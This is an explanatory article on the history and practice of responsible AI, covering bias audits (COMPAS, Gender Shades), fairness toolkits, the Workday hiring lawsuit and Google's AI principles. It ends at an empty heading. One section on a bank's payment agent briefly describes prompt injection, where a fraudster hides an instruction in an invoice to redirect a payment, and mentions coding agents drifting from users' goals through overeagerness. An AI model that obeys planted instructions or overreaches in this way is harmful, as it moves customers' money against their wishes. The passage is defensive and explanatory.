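# Responsible AI: how the practice developed and what AI agents change

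## What responsible AI is and who practises it

Responsible AI is the organised practice of finding, reducing and answering for the harms of the AI systems a company builds or uses. Technology companies took it up in the late 2010s, when the systems at issue mostly scored or sorted people. They later extended it to systems that generate text and images, and then to systems that act through other software.

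Sarah Bird, Microsoft's chief product officer of responsible AI, told the newsletter Turing Post in 2026 that the aim is to make a system worth trusting for a particular job. A bank might sensibly trust a system to draft a letter that an employee will edit, but not to decide who gets a mortgage. Bird said people should carry the responsibility, rather than the AI, so the name is slightly misleading.

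### A working week

Most responsible AI work consists of routine tasks. Before a system is built, a practitioner writes or checks an impact assessment, a written account of whom the system could harm and how. Once the system can be tested, engineers measure its errors and compare its results across groups of people. Testers may also try red teaming, which is deliberately trying to make the system fail or cause harm. People from outside the product team then review the system before release. The team documents the system's uses, tests and limits in a model card, or in a system card if the document covers a whole product. After launch, somebody has to monitor the system, log complaints and manage the response when something goes wrong.

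Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes how the company reviews AI projects. An employee who proposes a generative AI feature answers a short set of factual questions, and the answers determine which requirements apply. A project also goes to a "Sensitive Uses" review if a foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. A model that scores loan applicants would plausibly meet the first criterion.

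Between July 2025 and June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, and more than 450 Sensitive Uses cases. Its red team ran over 100 operations in 2025, and the company wrote response playbooks for 13 kinds of incident. These counts don't show how many launches the reviewers changed or how much harm they prevented.

Bird told Turing Post that the team used to ask engineers to describe their systems on forms, but now uses software to inspect code for risks directly.

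### Who does the work, and who can stop a release

*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (Rismani and Moon, 2022) sorts the field into seven occupations, based on 79 job postings from March 2020 to March 2022 and interviews with 14 practitioners. Engineers build tools that monitor for problems such as bias, and data scientists evaluate models against fairness measures. Policy analysts interpret laws, managers fit responsible AI practices into product development, and directors set the company's overall direction. The other two occupations are technical researchers and researchers who study policy and social effects. Small and medium-sized firms often cannot afford such staff and rely on consultants or free guidance.

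These jobs are fairly new. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of practitioners and concluded that most technology companies began actively engaging with responsible AI in 2018. In the early studies, researchers found individual advocates improvising, often without a mandate. From 2023 onward, researchers more often found people with dedicated posts and set procedures.

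At Microsoft, a central Office of Responsible AI advises product teams on high-impact uses. A council above it, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, includes vice presidents from every part of the business. "Champions" in the product groups help their colleagues apply the company's internal standard day to day. Lawyers, policy staff and engineers check the documents that Microsoft publishes about its models.

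None of these titles by itself gives its holder the power to stop a launch. A reviewer without that power can only advise, so a review's influence depends on the authority the company gives it. Banks have considered this for longer than companies in most other industries. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models among the documents that US regulators withdrew in April 2026.

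The replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise to judge a model, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get it changed. The regulators generally expect banks to validate a model, checking that it performs as intended, before first using it. But they accept that a bank with an urgent business need may use a model sooner, with tighter limits or closer monitoring. They also say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices and breaches of law. So even in banking, the power to stop a model depends largely on how the bank has arranged its own hierarchy.

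### Three systems at one bank

What can go wrong depends on the kind of system. Suppose a bank introduces three of them over several years.

A predictive model outputs a score, label or forecast. A bank, for example, can give a model records of past loans so that it estimates how likely each new applicant is to repay. If loan officers once turned away reliable borrowers from certain neighbourhoods, the scores will reflect those decisions. The scores can also become less accurate when the economy changes, or mislead a manager who uses them for an untested purpose, such as setting credit card limits. Staff can check the model by comparing its forecasts with what borrowers later did, but the check is incomplete because the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

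Next the bank adds a chatbot to answer customers. This is a generative model, one that produces open-ended text, images, sound or code. It might quote an interest rate that the bank does not offer, or reveal something about another customer. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on generative AI, says such systems are harder to test because nobody can list all the possible outputs in advance and the same question can produce different answers. A tester can run last year's loan applications through the scoring model and count the mistakes, but has to sample the chatbot's conversations and decide what counts as a mistake. Companies therefore add guardrails, which are filters, instructions or restrictions that block unwanted outputs.

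Finally the bank connects the chatbot to its payment system, and a customer asks it to pay the month's bills. The chatbot is now an AI agent, a system built on a generative model that plans several steps and acts through software tools. It reads the invoices in the customer's inbox and schedules transfers. A person used to read the chatbot's answer before anything happened, but the agent may send money before anyone checks the transfer. A fraudster could hide an instruction in an invoice to pay a different account. This is called prompt injection, which means planting text in material a model reads to try to change what the model does.

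An agent can do damage without any attacker. Turing Post reports that Google DeepMind analysed a million records of coding agents at work and attributed most of the events it flagged to misread instructions or overeagerness to reach the user's goal. Each step may look reasonable while the whole sequence drifts from what the person wanted. The bank can respond by narrowing the agent's action space, the set of actions its tools and permissions allow, so that it can read every account but pay from only one. The bank can also add an approval step, where the agent must wait for a person's consent. This makes most sense for payments the bank could not reverse.

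The bank may be using an agent that another organisation built. Responsible AI staff call the organisation that builds a system the developer and the one that puts it to use the deployer. A developer can test a model for dangerous abilities in general, but only the deployer knows that this agent can reach customers' savings.

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and other US bank regulators applies to the scoring model in this example but excludes generative and agentic AI, which the regulators consider too new and fast-changing. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell points out that general expectations about risk management still apply to these systems, and that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use them. For now, the bank has the most specific official advice on its scoring model, the oldest of its three systems. Companies' own arrangements also lag behind their use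 of AI. Raza and colleagues cite figures in which 74% of organisations reported using generative AI, but 26% reported a comprehensive, organisation-wide responsible AI strategy.

### Ethics, safety and governance

Several related fields work on the same systems, and they overlap. AI ethics is the study of what is right, including whether a bank should price loans by predicted individual risk at all. AI safety is concerned with accidents, misuse and loss of human control, above all in very capable systems. It includes alignment, the effort to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended. AI governance covers the rules and institutions, inside companies and in law, that determine who makes decisions and who is accountable for the result. Responsible AI draws on all of these in a narrower setting, that of an organisation with a particular product and a launch date.

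Agents have increased the overlap. Microsoft's framework for its most advanced models now includes loss of control, a long-standing concern of safety researchers. If the bank's agent pays the wrong account, the safety team has to explain the accident, the security team may have to trace an attack, and someone has to decide who compensates the customer.

### From research on bias to company principles

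Researchers had described the central problem of the scoring model long before companies hired people to deal with it. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum called a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly. They traced bias to three sources, all of which could affect the bank's model. Preexisting bias comes from society, like the old refusals in the loan records. Technical bias comes from the limits of the tool, such as an application form with no way to enter irregular income. Emergent bias appears in use, for instance when the bank uses a score designed for salaried workers to assess a generation of freelancers.

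In the 2010s a research community formed around fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning. Public attention followed, helped by a 2016 audit of COMPAS, a score that US courts used to predict reoffending. Companies responded by publishing principles, as Google did in 2018. Microsoft's *Principles and approach* lists six: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability.

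Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, collected 84 such documents from companies, governments, professional bodies and others. Of these, 88% appeared after 2016. Private companies wrote 19 and government agencies 18. The United States and the United Kingdom together produced 34, while no African or South American country had issued one of its own. The researchers grouped the contents under eleven values.

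| Value | Documents (of 84) | Some of the ideas counted under it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explanation, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, access, redress |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability |
| Privacy | 47 | personal information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, the common good |
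| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

No value appeared in every document, but the five most common each appeared in more than half. Even documents that named the same value could differ on what it required. Jobin and colleagues found that organisations calling for transparency wanted quite different things disclosed, from source code to a system's limitations. Data protection offices and non-profit groups were the main advocates of audits, while technical solutions came mostly from the private sector.

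### Why principles were not enough

The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt drew a harsher conclusion from the same 84 documents. They had largely converged on values that resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics, which medicine has used with some success. Mittelstadt (2019) argued in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that this success depended on conditions that AI development lacks.

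Doctors share a basic aim, the patient's health, and owe patients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers at a company have no equivalent of the patient, and the company's main duty is to its shareholders. Medicine also has a long professional history in which scandals led to specific rules, such as the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines and have no comparable shared account of good conduct.

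AI teams also had no proven method for turning a principle into a decision about a particular case, whereas hospitals have ethics committees and precedents for this. A word like "fair" left the teams much to decide. Suppose a bank has two groups of 100 loan applicants, and 80 people in the first group and 60 in the second would repay. A model that predicted repayment perfectly would approve all of those people and no one else, so the approval rates would be 80% and 60%. If the bank insisted on equal rates of 70%, it would have to refuse ten reliable borrowers in the first group and lend to ten people in the second who would default. Either policy could be called fair, so the bank cannot choose between them just by committing to fairness.

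Medicine's last advantage is that it can enforce its standards. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and an injured patient can sue. Software engineers in most countries do not need a licence, so they can keep working even if a professional association expels them.

Mittelstadt accepted that hospitals and drug companies also face commercial pressure, but argued that they do so under strict regulation that protects patients, while the rules on AI were patchy. Research on codes of conduct also suggests that enforcement matters. One study found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis across professions detected no effect from merely having a code, but did find one where organisations built the code into their culture and actively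 enforced it.

That last finding leaves some room for hope. Mittelstadt's title claims only that principles are insufficient, and the paper recommends ways to support them, including independent audits, licences for developers of high-risk systems, and more scrutiny of companies' business models than of individual engineers' morals. Methods have since improved the most. Deng and colleagues describe fairness testing and documentation becoming regular work at many firms. The missing duty of loyalty is harder to establish. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes treating conversational agents as fiduciaries, like doctors and lawyers. Under such a duty, the bank's chatbot could not steer a customer towards the bank's own loan when it had reason to think another lender's would suit the customer better.

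## The COMPAS and Gender Shades audits: measuring bias in predictive models

An algorithmic audit is a test of how a system behaves, usually by people who did not build it. Two audits shaped the way companies now measure bias. In 2016 journalists compared the risk scores of criminal defendants in a Florida county with what they did next. In 2018 two researchers published the results of running photographs of politicians through commercial face-analysis software. Without access to the code, both teams counted a system's mistakes separately for different groups of people, which is still the core of most bias testing.

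### ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS

COMPAS is a set of risk scores that the company Northpointe sold to courts, jails and probation services across the United States. In Broward County, Florida, most people answered its questionnaire when they entered the jail. The software turned their answers into a score from 1 to 10 for the risk of reoffending, and the county used the score mainly to decide whom to release before trial.

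Hardly anyone had checked such scores for racial bias. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, by the American newsroom ProPublica, cites a 2013 review of 19 risk tools. For most of them, only one or two American studies had tested whether the tool's predictions were accurate, and the tool's developers had often run those studies. When ProPublica's reporters asked about racial bias, one of the reviewers said the data did not exist.

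The reporters used Florida's open-records law to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these people to court records by name and date of birth, then checked 400 cases and found errors in just under 4%. They counted someone as a reoffender if the records showed a new offence within two years, excluding traffic tickets and some minor violations. Northpointe labelled scores of 1 to 4 "low", so the reporters treated a score of 5 or higher as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

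Their central comparison used 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. The results for Black and white defendants were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, scored low | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, scored higher | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, scored low | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, scored higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
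| Share of higher scorers who reoffended | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-reoffenders who had received a higher score from COMPAS. Among Black defendants it was 805 out of 1,795, almost twice the rate among white defendants. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders who had received a low score, and it was far higher among white defendants than among Black defendants.

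ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later reoffending, and found Black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence than the table because COMPAS's formula is secret. If the formula handles age differently from the regression, some of the effect of age can show up as an effect of race.

### Northpointe's reply

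In *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe, later rebranded as equivant, reanalysed the data and "unequivocally" rejected the charge of racial bias. It relied on the kind of comparison in the table's last row. Among people with higher scores, roughly the same share of each group reoffended, so a judge could read a score the same way whatever the defendant's race. Statisticians call this property predictive parity. Other critics of the audit found that COMPAS also met a related standard, calibration, which requires each score from 1 to 10 to correspond to the same risk of reoffending in both groups.

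The same defence does not hold when comparing women with men. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of the women COMPAS rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of the men. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe offered a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified a mistake in the audit. The reporters had applied their two-year cutoff only to people who did not reoffend, so the data included reoffenders whom the rule should have excluded. This raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to about 45%, which inflates the figures in the last row of the table. The main finding still holds because the mistake barely changes the two error rates, one of which is calculated only for people who did not reoffend and the other only for people who did.

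### Why both sides could be right

The two sides were using the same table and reading different rows. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that those rows are tied together by arithmetic:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that reoffends. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with higher scores who reoffend. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates.

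The formula follows from counting the people who get higher scores. Those who reoffend are true positives, a share p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. The rest are false positives. If PPV is 0.6, there are four false positives for every six true positives, so multiplying the true positives' share by (1 − PPV)/PPV gives the false positives' share. Dividing that by 1 − p, the share of the group who did not reoffend, gives the false positive rate.

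Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 3,000 defendants each. In group A the base rate is 0.5, so 1,500 people reoffend. The tool gives higher scores to 65% of them, or 975. Those 975 must be 60% of everyone with a higher score, so another 650 people get higher scores and do not reoffend. The false positive rate is 650 out of the 1,500 people who do not reoffend, or about 43%.

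In group B the base rate is 0.4, so 1,200 people reoffend and the tool catches 780 of them. If a high score is to mean the same thing as in group A, the tool must also wrongly flag 520 of the 1,800 people who do not reoffend, or about 29%. The tool then catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups, and a high score implies the same chance of reoffending, but people who do not reoffend are still far more likely to be wrongly flagged if they belong to group A.

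The tool's maker could close that gap, but doing so would create another problem. It could lower group A's false positive rate to 29% while keeping PPV at 0.6, but then the tool would miss about 57% of group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. Or it could equalise both error rates and let PPV vary. A higher score would then mean a 69% chance of reoffending in group A and 60% in group B, and a judge would have a reason to treat the same score differently by group.

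In the Broward data, the base rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, so with roughly equal PPVs, COMPAS was bound to have some imbalance in its errors. Chouldechova also tested the objection that the reporters had put the cutoff between low and higher scores in the wrong place. The imbalance was still large when she counted only scores above 7 as high risk, as some critics preferred.

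*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores that express a probability, without any cutoff. It considered three conditions. Scores must be calibrated within each group, people who reoffend must have the same average score in each group, and so must people who do not. A scoring method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. Even meeting them approximately requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The proof applies however the scores are assigned, so replacing the software with a panel of human experts would not remove the conflict.

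When base rates are equal, a tool can meet all three conditions without being useful. The simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score.

These results do not settle which condition a court should want. Kleinberg and colleagues declined to recommend one. Chouldechova argued that it depends on what happens to people with high scores, and calculated the effect of jailing everyone with a higher score for 12 months and releasing everyone else. At Broward's error rates, Black defendants who would not have reoffended would serve 5.4 months on average, and comparable white defendants 2.8 months. If a higher score brought help, such as drug treatment, the imbalance would favor Black defendants.

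The base rate is also unreliable as a measure of crime, because the data only record who was caught and courts want to predict who will commit a crime. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, some of the gap between 51% and 39% comes from policing. A calibrated score would then reproduce that disparity, and checking it against the same records would not reveal the problem. This is another case of Friedman and Nissenbaum's preexisting bias, here in the outcome data used to test the score.

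### Gender Shades

A good face classifier can come close to perfect accuracy in judging whether a photograph shows a man or a woman, while forecasting a crime will always involve error. Near-perfect prediction is one of the two situations in which the fairness conditions stop conflicting. If the classifier fails one group much more often than another, its developer can usually improve the results for that group without making them worse for anyone else.

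*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined the photographs researchers used to test these systems. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of one standard collection, the US government's IJB-A, and 86.2% of another. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A were women with darker skin, so a system could misclassify a third of them and lose only about 1.5 percentage points of overall accuracy.

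"Gender Shades" used its own dataset of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. The researchers chose countries with many women in parliament, and balanced African countries against Nordic ones to get a wide range of skin tones. Three people labelled the faces, and a dermatologist made the final decision on skin type using the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. Types one to three counted as lighter and four to six as darker. The sex labels came from names, titles and appearance. They had only two values because the companies' software had only two, so the audit could not measure how the software treats transgender people.

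Official portraits are easy to analyze because they are well lit and the subject faces the camera. The researchers sent them to services from Microsoft, IBM and Face++, a brand of the Chinese company Megvii. Gebru, one of the researchers, worked at Microsoft when she helped test its service.

All three services did worst on darker-skinned women, misclassifying up to 34.7% of them, compared with at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Testing skin type and sex separately would have understated the problem. Face++ misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but only 0.7% of darker-skinned men, so its average error rate for darker-skinned people was well below its rate for the women.

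### The 2019 re-audit

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested whether publicity changes a product. In August 2018 they ran the same portraits through new versions of the three services. They also tested services from Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named.

| Company | Darker-skinned women, first audit | Lighter-skinned men, first audit | Darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
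|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.8% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions, and each had cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by at least 17 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos still had error rates about as high as the named companies' had been a year earlier.

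This is some of the best evidence that a public audit can get a product fixed, but it doesn't come from an experiment. The first round didn't test Amazon or Kairos, so their products may also have been improving, from a worse start. The named companies also knew what kind of test they would face, and might have improved more on formal portraits than on ordinary snapshots. Amazon objected that the audit tested the wrong feature, since police would use its software to match faces, not to guess anyone's sex.

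The re-audit could show only whether the software had become more accurate, not whether software should label people's sex at all. Microsoft later decided that its own software should not, and withdrew the feature under its Responsible AI Standard.

### What the fairness toolkits compute

Free software soon let companies run such tests themselves. IBM released AI Fairness 360 in 2018. Microsoft followed with Fairlearn, which Sarah Bird and colleagues introduced in a 2020 paper. Both toolkits use a model's predictions, the correct answers, and a label for each person's group to calculate error rates and selection rates for each group and the gaps between them.

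One common measure divides the selection rate of one group by that of another. If an employer's screening tool passes 30 of 100 older applicants and 50 of 100 younger ones, the ratio is 0.6. Since 1978, US agencies have treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination in hiring, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule.

The toolkits can also try to shrink a gap, and there are three points at which they can step in.

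**Before training**, they change the data. One method, reweighing, gives each record a weight so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. In the earlier example with two groups of 3,000, half of group A and 40% of group B reoffended. Reweighing would count each group A reoffender as 0.9 of a person and each group B reoffender as 1.125, with matching adjustments for everyone else, so that both groups had a weighted reoffending rate of 45%. The model would then learn from data with equal base rates, but the people it later scored would still have unequal ones, so Chouldechova's formula would still apply to the results.

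**During training**, they change the model's training objective. Fairlearn lets a team pick a measure, such as the gap in false positive rates, and set a limit on it. The software then retrains the model repeatedly, giving more weight to the cases that push the gap over the limit. One of its main methods produces several models and picks one at random for each prediction, so two identical applicants could get different answers, which a bank would struggle to explain to a customer.

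**After training**, they change how the model's scores become decisions, usually by setting a different cutoff for each group. This takes little work and leaves the model unchanged, so it works on a model that a company has bought and cannot retrain. But the system must know each person's group when it makes a decision, and treating people differently by group can be illegal. Since 1991, US law has barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race or sex.

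So the toolkits automate the calculation and leave the choice of measure to the team.

### What product teams needed

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Kenneth Holstein and colleagues interviewed 35 people who worked on machine learning products and surveyed 267 more to learn what would help them make their systems fairer. Two of the researchers, Miroslav Dudík and Hanna Wallach, later worked on Fairlearn.

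Academic research at the time mostly took the data as given and looked for a fairer algorithm. The practitioners were more interested in changing the data. They could often collect more, and they wanted to know what to collect, from whom and how much. Collecting the right data could be hard even for a team that had identified its problem. One interviewee worked on software that recognises celebrities and knew it had too few pictures of some Taiwanese stars, but nobody on the team knew what those stars looked like, so nobody could check new pictures of them.

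Many teams also had no information about their users' race, sex or age, often because privacy rules or company policy stopped them from collecting it. Without these group labels, a team cannot calculate any of the numbers in the COMPAS table or use either toolkit. Some interviewees used coarser information instead, such as the area a user lived in.

Teams often learned of a problem from a customer's complaint or a news story. They wanted ways to find problems before release and help in judging which ones were serious. They also worried that a fix for one group would cause unnoticed problems for another. Many of their products were search engines, chatbots or tutoring software, where it is unclear what a false positive rate would measure.

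The 2019 study relied on people willing to talk about fairness, who probably cared about it more than most. If so, ordinary teams were worse off than those in the study. Data about who the users are is still scarce, and this shortage is now central to the largest lawsuit over AI hiring tools.

### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to receive and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it and every employer rejected him. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, some rejections arrived outside business hours and within an hour of the application. In February 2023, Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers.

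In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Workday argued that it only supplies software and that employers make the decisions. The judge found it plausible that employers had handed part of the decision to Workday. Under that reasoning, a developer could be liable along with the companies that deploy its product.

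The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) went further and let applicants over 40 join an age discrimination claim together. Workday had said that it does not recommend candidates, but the judge pointed to its Candidate Skills Match tool, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". She reasoned that whether such a system disadvantages older people is a question about the system, so the answer should be the same for every applicant it scored. The standard at that stage was low, since Mobley only had to make plausible allegations. The order's only direct effect was that other applicants would be told about the case.

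More than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 the judge allowed the claims under California law to proceed, and in July, as Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports, she refused to let Workday appeal early against the ruling on age claims. In September the plaintiffs asked to represent nationwide classes of applicants, with claims about race, sex and disability as well as age. According to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), the plaintiffs say that people sent more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024.

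Workday replied on November 10, 2026, opposing the classes and asking the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), which is based on the court filings, the company says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, because each employer chooses whether to switch the features on. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contain no ages.

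The plaintiffs have to show that the software passes over older applicants at a higher rate, but nobody has data on applicants' ages. Holstein's interviewees had the same problem. The lack of age data does not prove that the tools are fair, either.

Workday compares the employers in the plaintiffs' statements: 112 had switched on one of the disputed features and nearly 500 had not, and applicants describe the same rejections and silence from both groups. This is weak evidence, because people joined the lawsuit after being turned down, so their statements would describe many rejections whether or not the software made any difference. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants succeed at employers with the features on and at employers with them off.

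The judge will hear both sides on March 9, 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. Private lawsuits like this one matter more now because President Trump ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to stop using the disparate impact theory. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* lists the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the laws against job discrimination, among the affected agencies.

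### Testing language models that screen applicants

Employers have also begun to use large language models, the generative models behind chatbots, to read applications. An auditor can test these models without knowing anything about real applicants by writing a résumé, submitting it several times with only the name changed, and checking whether the answers differ.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral for hiring bias. They made the task more like real hiring by adding a company's name, text from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed between demographic groups by up to 12%. Instructing the models not to discriminate didn't remove these differences, although earlier tests had suggested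 that such an instruction was enough to remove bias.

When there was a gap, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also found higher scores for women, but lower ones for Black men. It tested older models with a different set-up. An employer therefore can't assume the direction of the bias from a published study, and has to test the model it uses with the instructions it will give.

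Removing the name isn't enough, because the models could also infer race from details such as the college a candidate attended. Mobley's lawyers make a similar point about his résumé, which lists Morehouse, a historically Black college.

Swapping names finds cases where a model treats identical résumés differently, but it would miss a model that marks everyone down for a long gap in employment, even if that rule mostly hurt women who had taken time off to raise children. That is disparate impact, the kind of harm alleged against Workday, and finding it still takes data on real applicants.

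Karvonen and Marks found a fix that worked more reliably than instructions. They located the patterns inside a model that represent race and sex and cancelled them out as the model processed text, which kept the gaps below 2.5%. This method requires access to the model's internal workings. Developers have that access, as do employers that run an open model on their own computers, but employers that use a closed model over the internet do not.

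## Google's AI Principles from 2018 to 2026

The COMPAS and Gender Shades audits measured how AI systems treated the people they assessed. In 2018, Google employees asked whether the company should build certain systems at all, and for whom. Google responded by publishing principles and a list of uses it would refuse. It has since rewritten the principles, dropped the list and signed a classified agreement with the US military. The case is therefore a fair test of what such a document commits a company to.

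### Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to apply machine learning to video from military drones. Analysts could not keep up with the footage, so software would pick out vehicles, people and other objects for them to examine. The technology site Gizmodo reported in March 2018 that Google was one of the contractors.

Google said its software only flagged images for people to review, and that the uses were non-offensive. Many employees were not reassured, since an image flagged for review could still lead to an air strike. By early April more than 3,000 of them had signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the project and to adopt and enforce a policy that Google would never build "warfare technology". About a dozen people resigned.

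On June 1, 2018, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. Pichai published the principles six days later.

### The 2018 text

Pichai's post, *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), set out seven objectives. Google's AI should benefit society, avoid unfair bias, be safe, answer to people, protect privacy, meet high scientific standards, and be available for uses that fit the other six. The post then named four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

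- technologies likely to cause overall harm, although Google might accept a material risk if it believed the benefits were substantially greater
- weapons, and other technologies whose main purpose or implementation is to injure people or directly help to injure them
- surveillance technologies that violate internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose conflicts with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights

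This was narrower than the policy the employees had asked for. Pichai wrote that Google would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

The list did not clearly rule out Maven. The main purpose of software that finds trucks in drone footage is to find trucks, but it may also directly help to injure people once an officer uses it to choose targets. A reader could defend either answer, but only Google's reading counted because no outside body had the power to rule on the question. Google could also change the text whenever it liked. US regulators can pursue a company that deceives consumers about its practices, but openly withdrawing a promise carries much less legal risk.

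The principles did seem to affect one large deal. In October 2018 Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required. The missing certifications might have ruled Google out anyway, so the decision is weak evidence that Google lost any business because of its principles.

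### How the reviews worked

Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, described the review system in December 2018. A "responsible innovation" team that included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers first assessed projects. Senior experts from across the company gave technical advice, and a council of executives handled the hardest cases, including those that affected several products.

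The reviewers considered the best and worst possible outcomes of a product or deal, and how likely and serious each was. By then they had finished more than 100 reviews, and most projects had passed. For research on lip-reading software, they had the researchers explain the model's limits and its benefits for disabled people, to make misuse less likely. Google also held back a general-purpose facial recognition service that its cloud customers could have built into their own products.

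In another case, reported by Reuters in 2021, a financial firm asked Google's cloud business to help it decide whom to lend money to. After weeks of discussion, Google turned the work down because the system might repeat past biases around race and gender. This is the same problem as with the bank's scoring model, seen from the developer's side. Google gave up a sale to follow its principle of avoiding unfair bias.

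The system depended heavily on product teams asking for guidance. Wired reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* (2024) that the responsible innovation team had stopped some releases, but that most teams could choose whether to consult it. A team that saw no problem in its own product had little reason to do so. By January 2024 the group had lost its leader and Google was restructuring it. A spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details. A few weeks later Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people because the pictures contained historical errors, though no evidence links that failure to the restructuring.

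By then Google had also adapted its reviews to generative AI. In a statement published by the office of US Senator Chuck Schumer, Google's Tulsee Doshi said that before a launch, a team should identify and document the potential harms, then choose training data, classifiers and filters to address them, and then test the product adversarially.

### The outside council

All of these reviewers worked for Google. On March 26, 2019, the company announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, a group of eight outsiders who would discuss hard cases such as facial recognition. Google planned to have it meet four times that year. The council's members included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, the head of a drone company, and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

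More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition to remove James, citing her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google defended the council by saying it wanted a range of views. On April 4, nine days after the announcement, Google dissolved the council, saying it could not work as planned "in the current environment".

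The council never met. It could only have given advice, so Google would have gained outside opinions without giving up control over its products or contracts.

### The departures of Gebru and Mitchell

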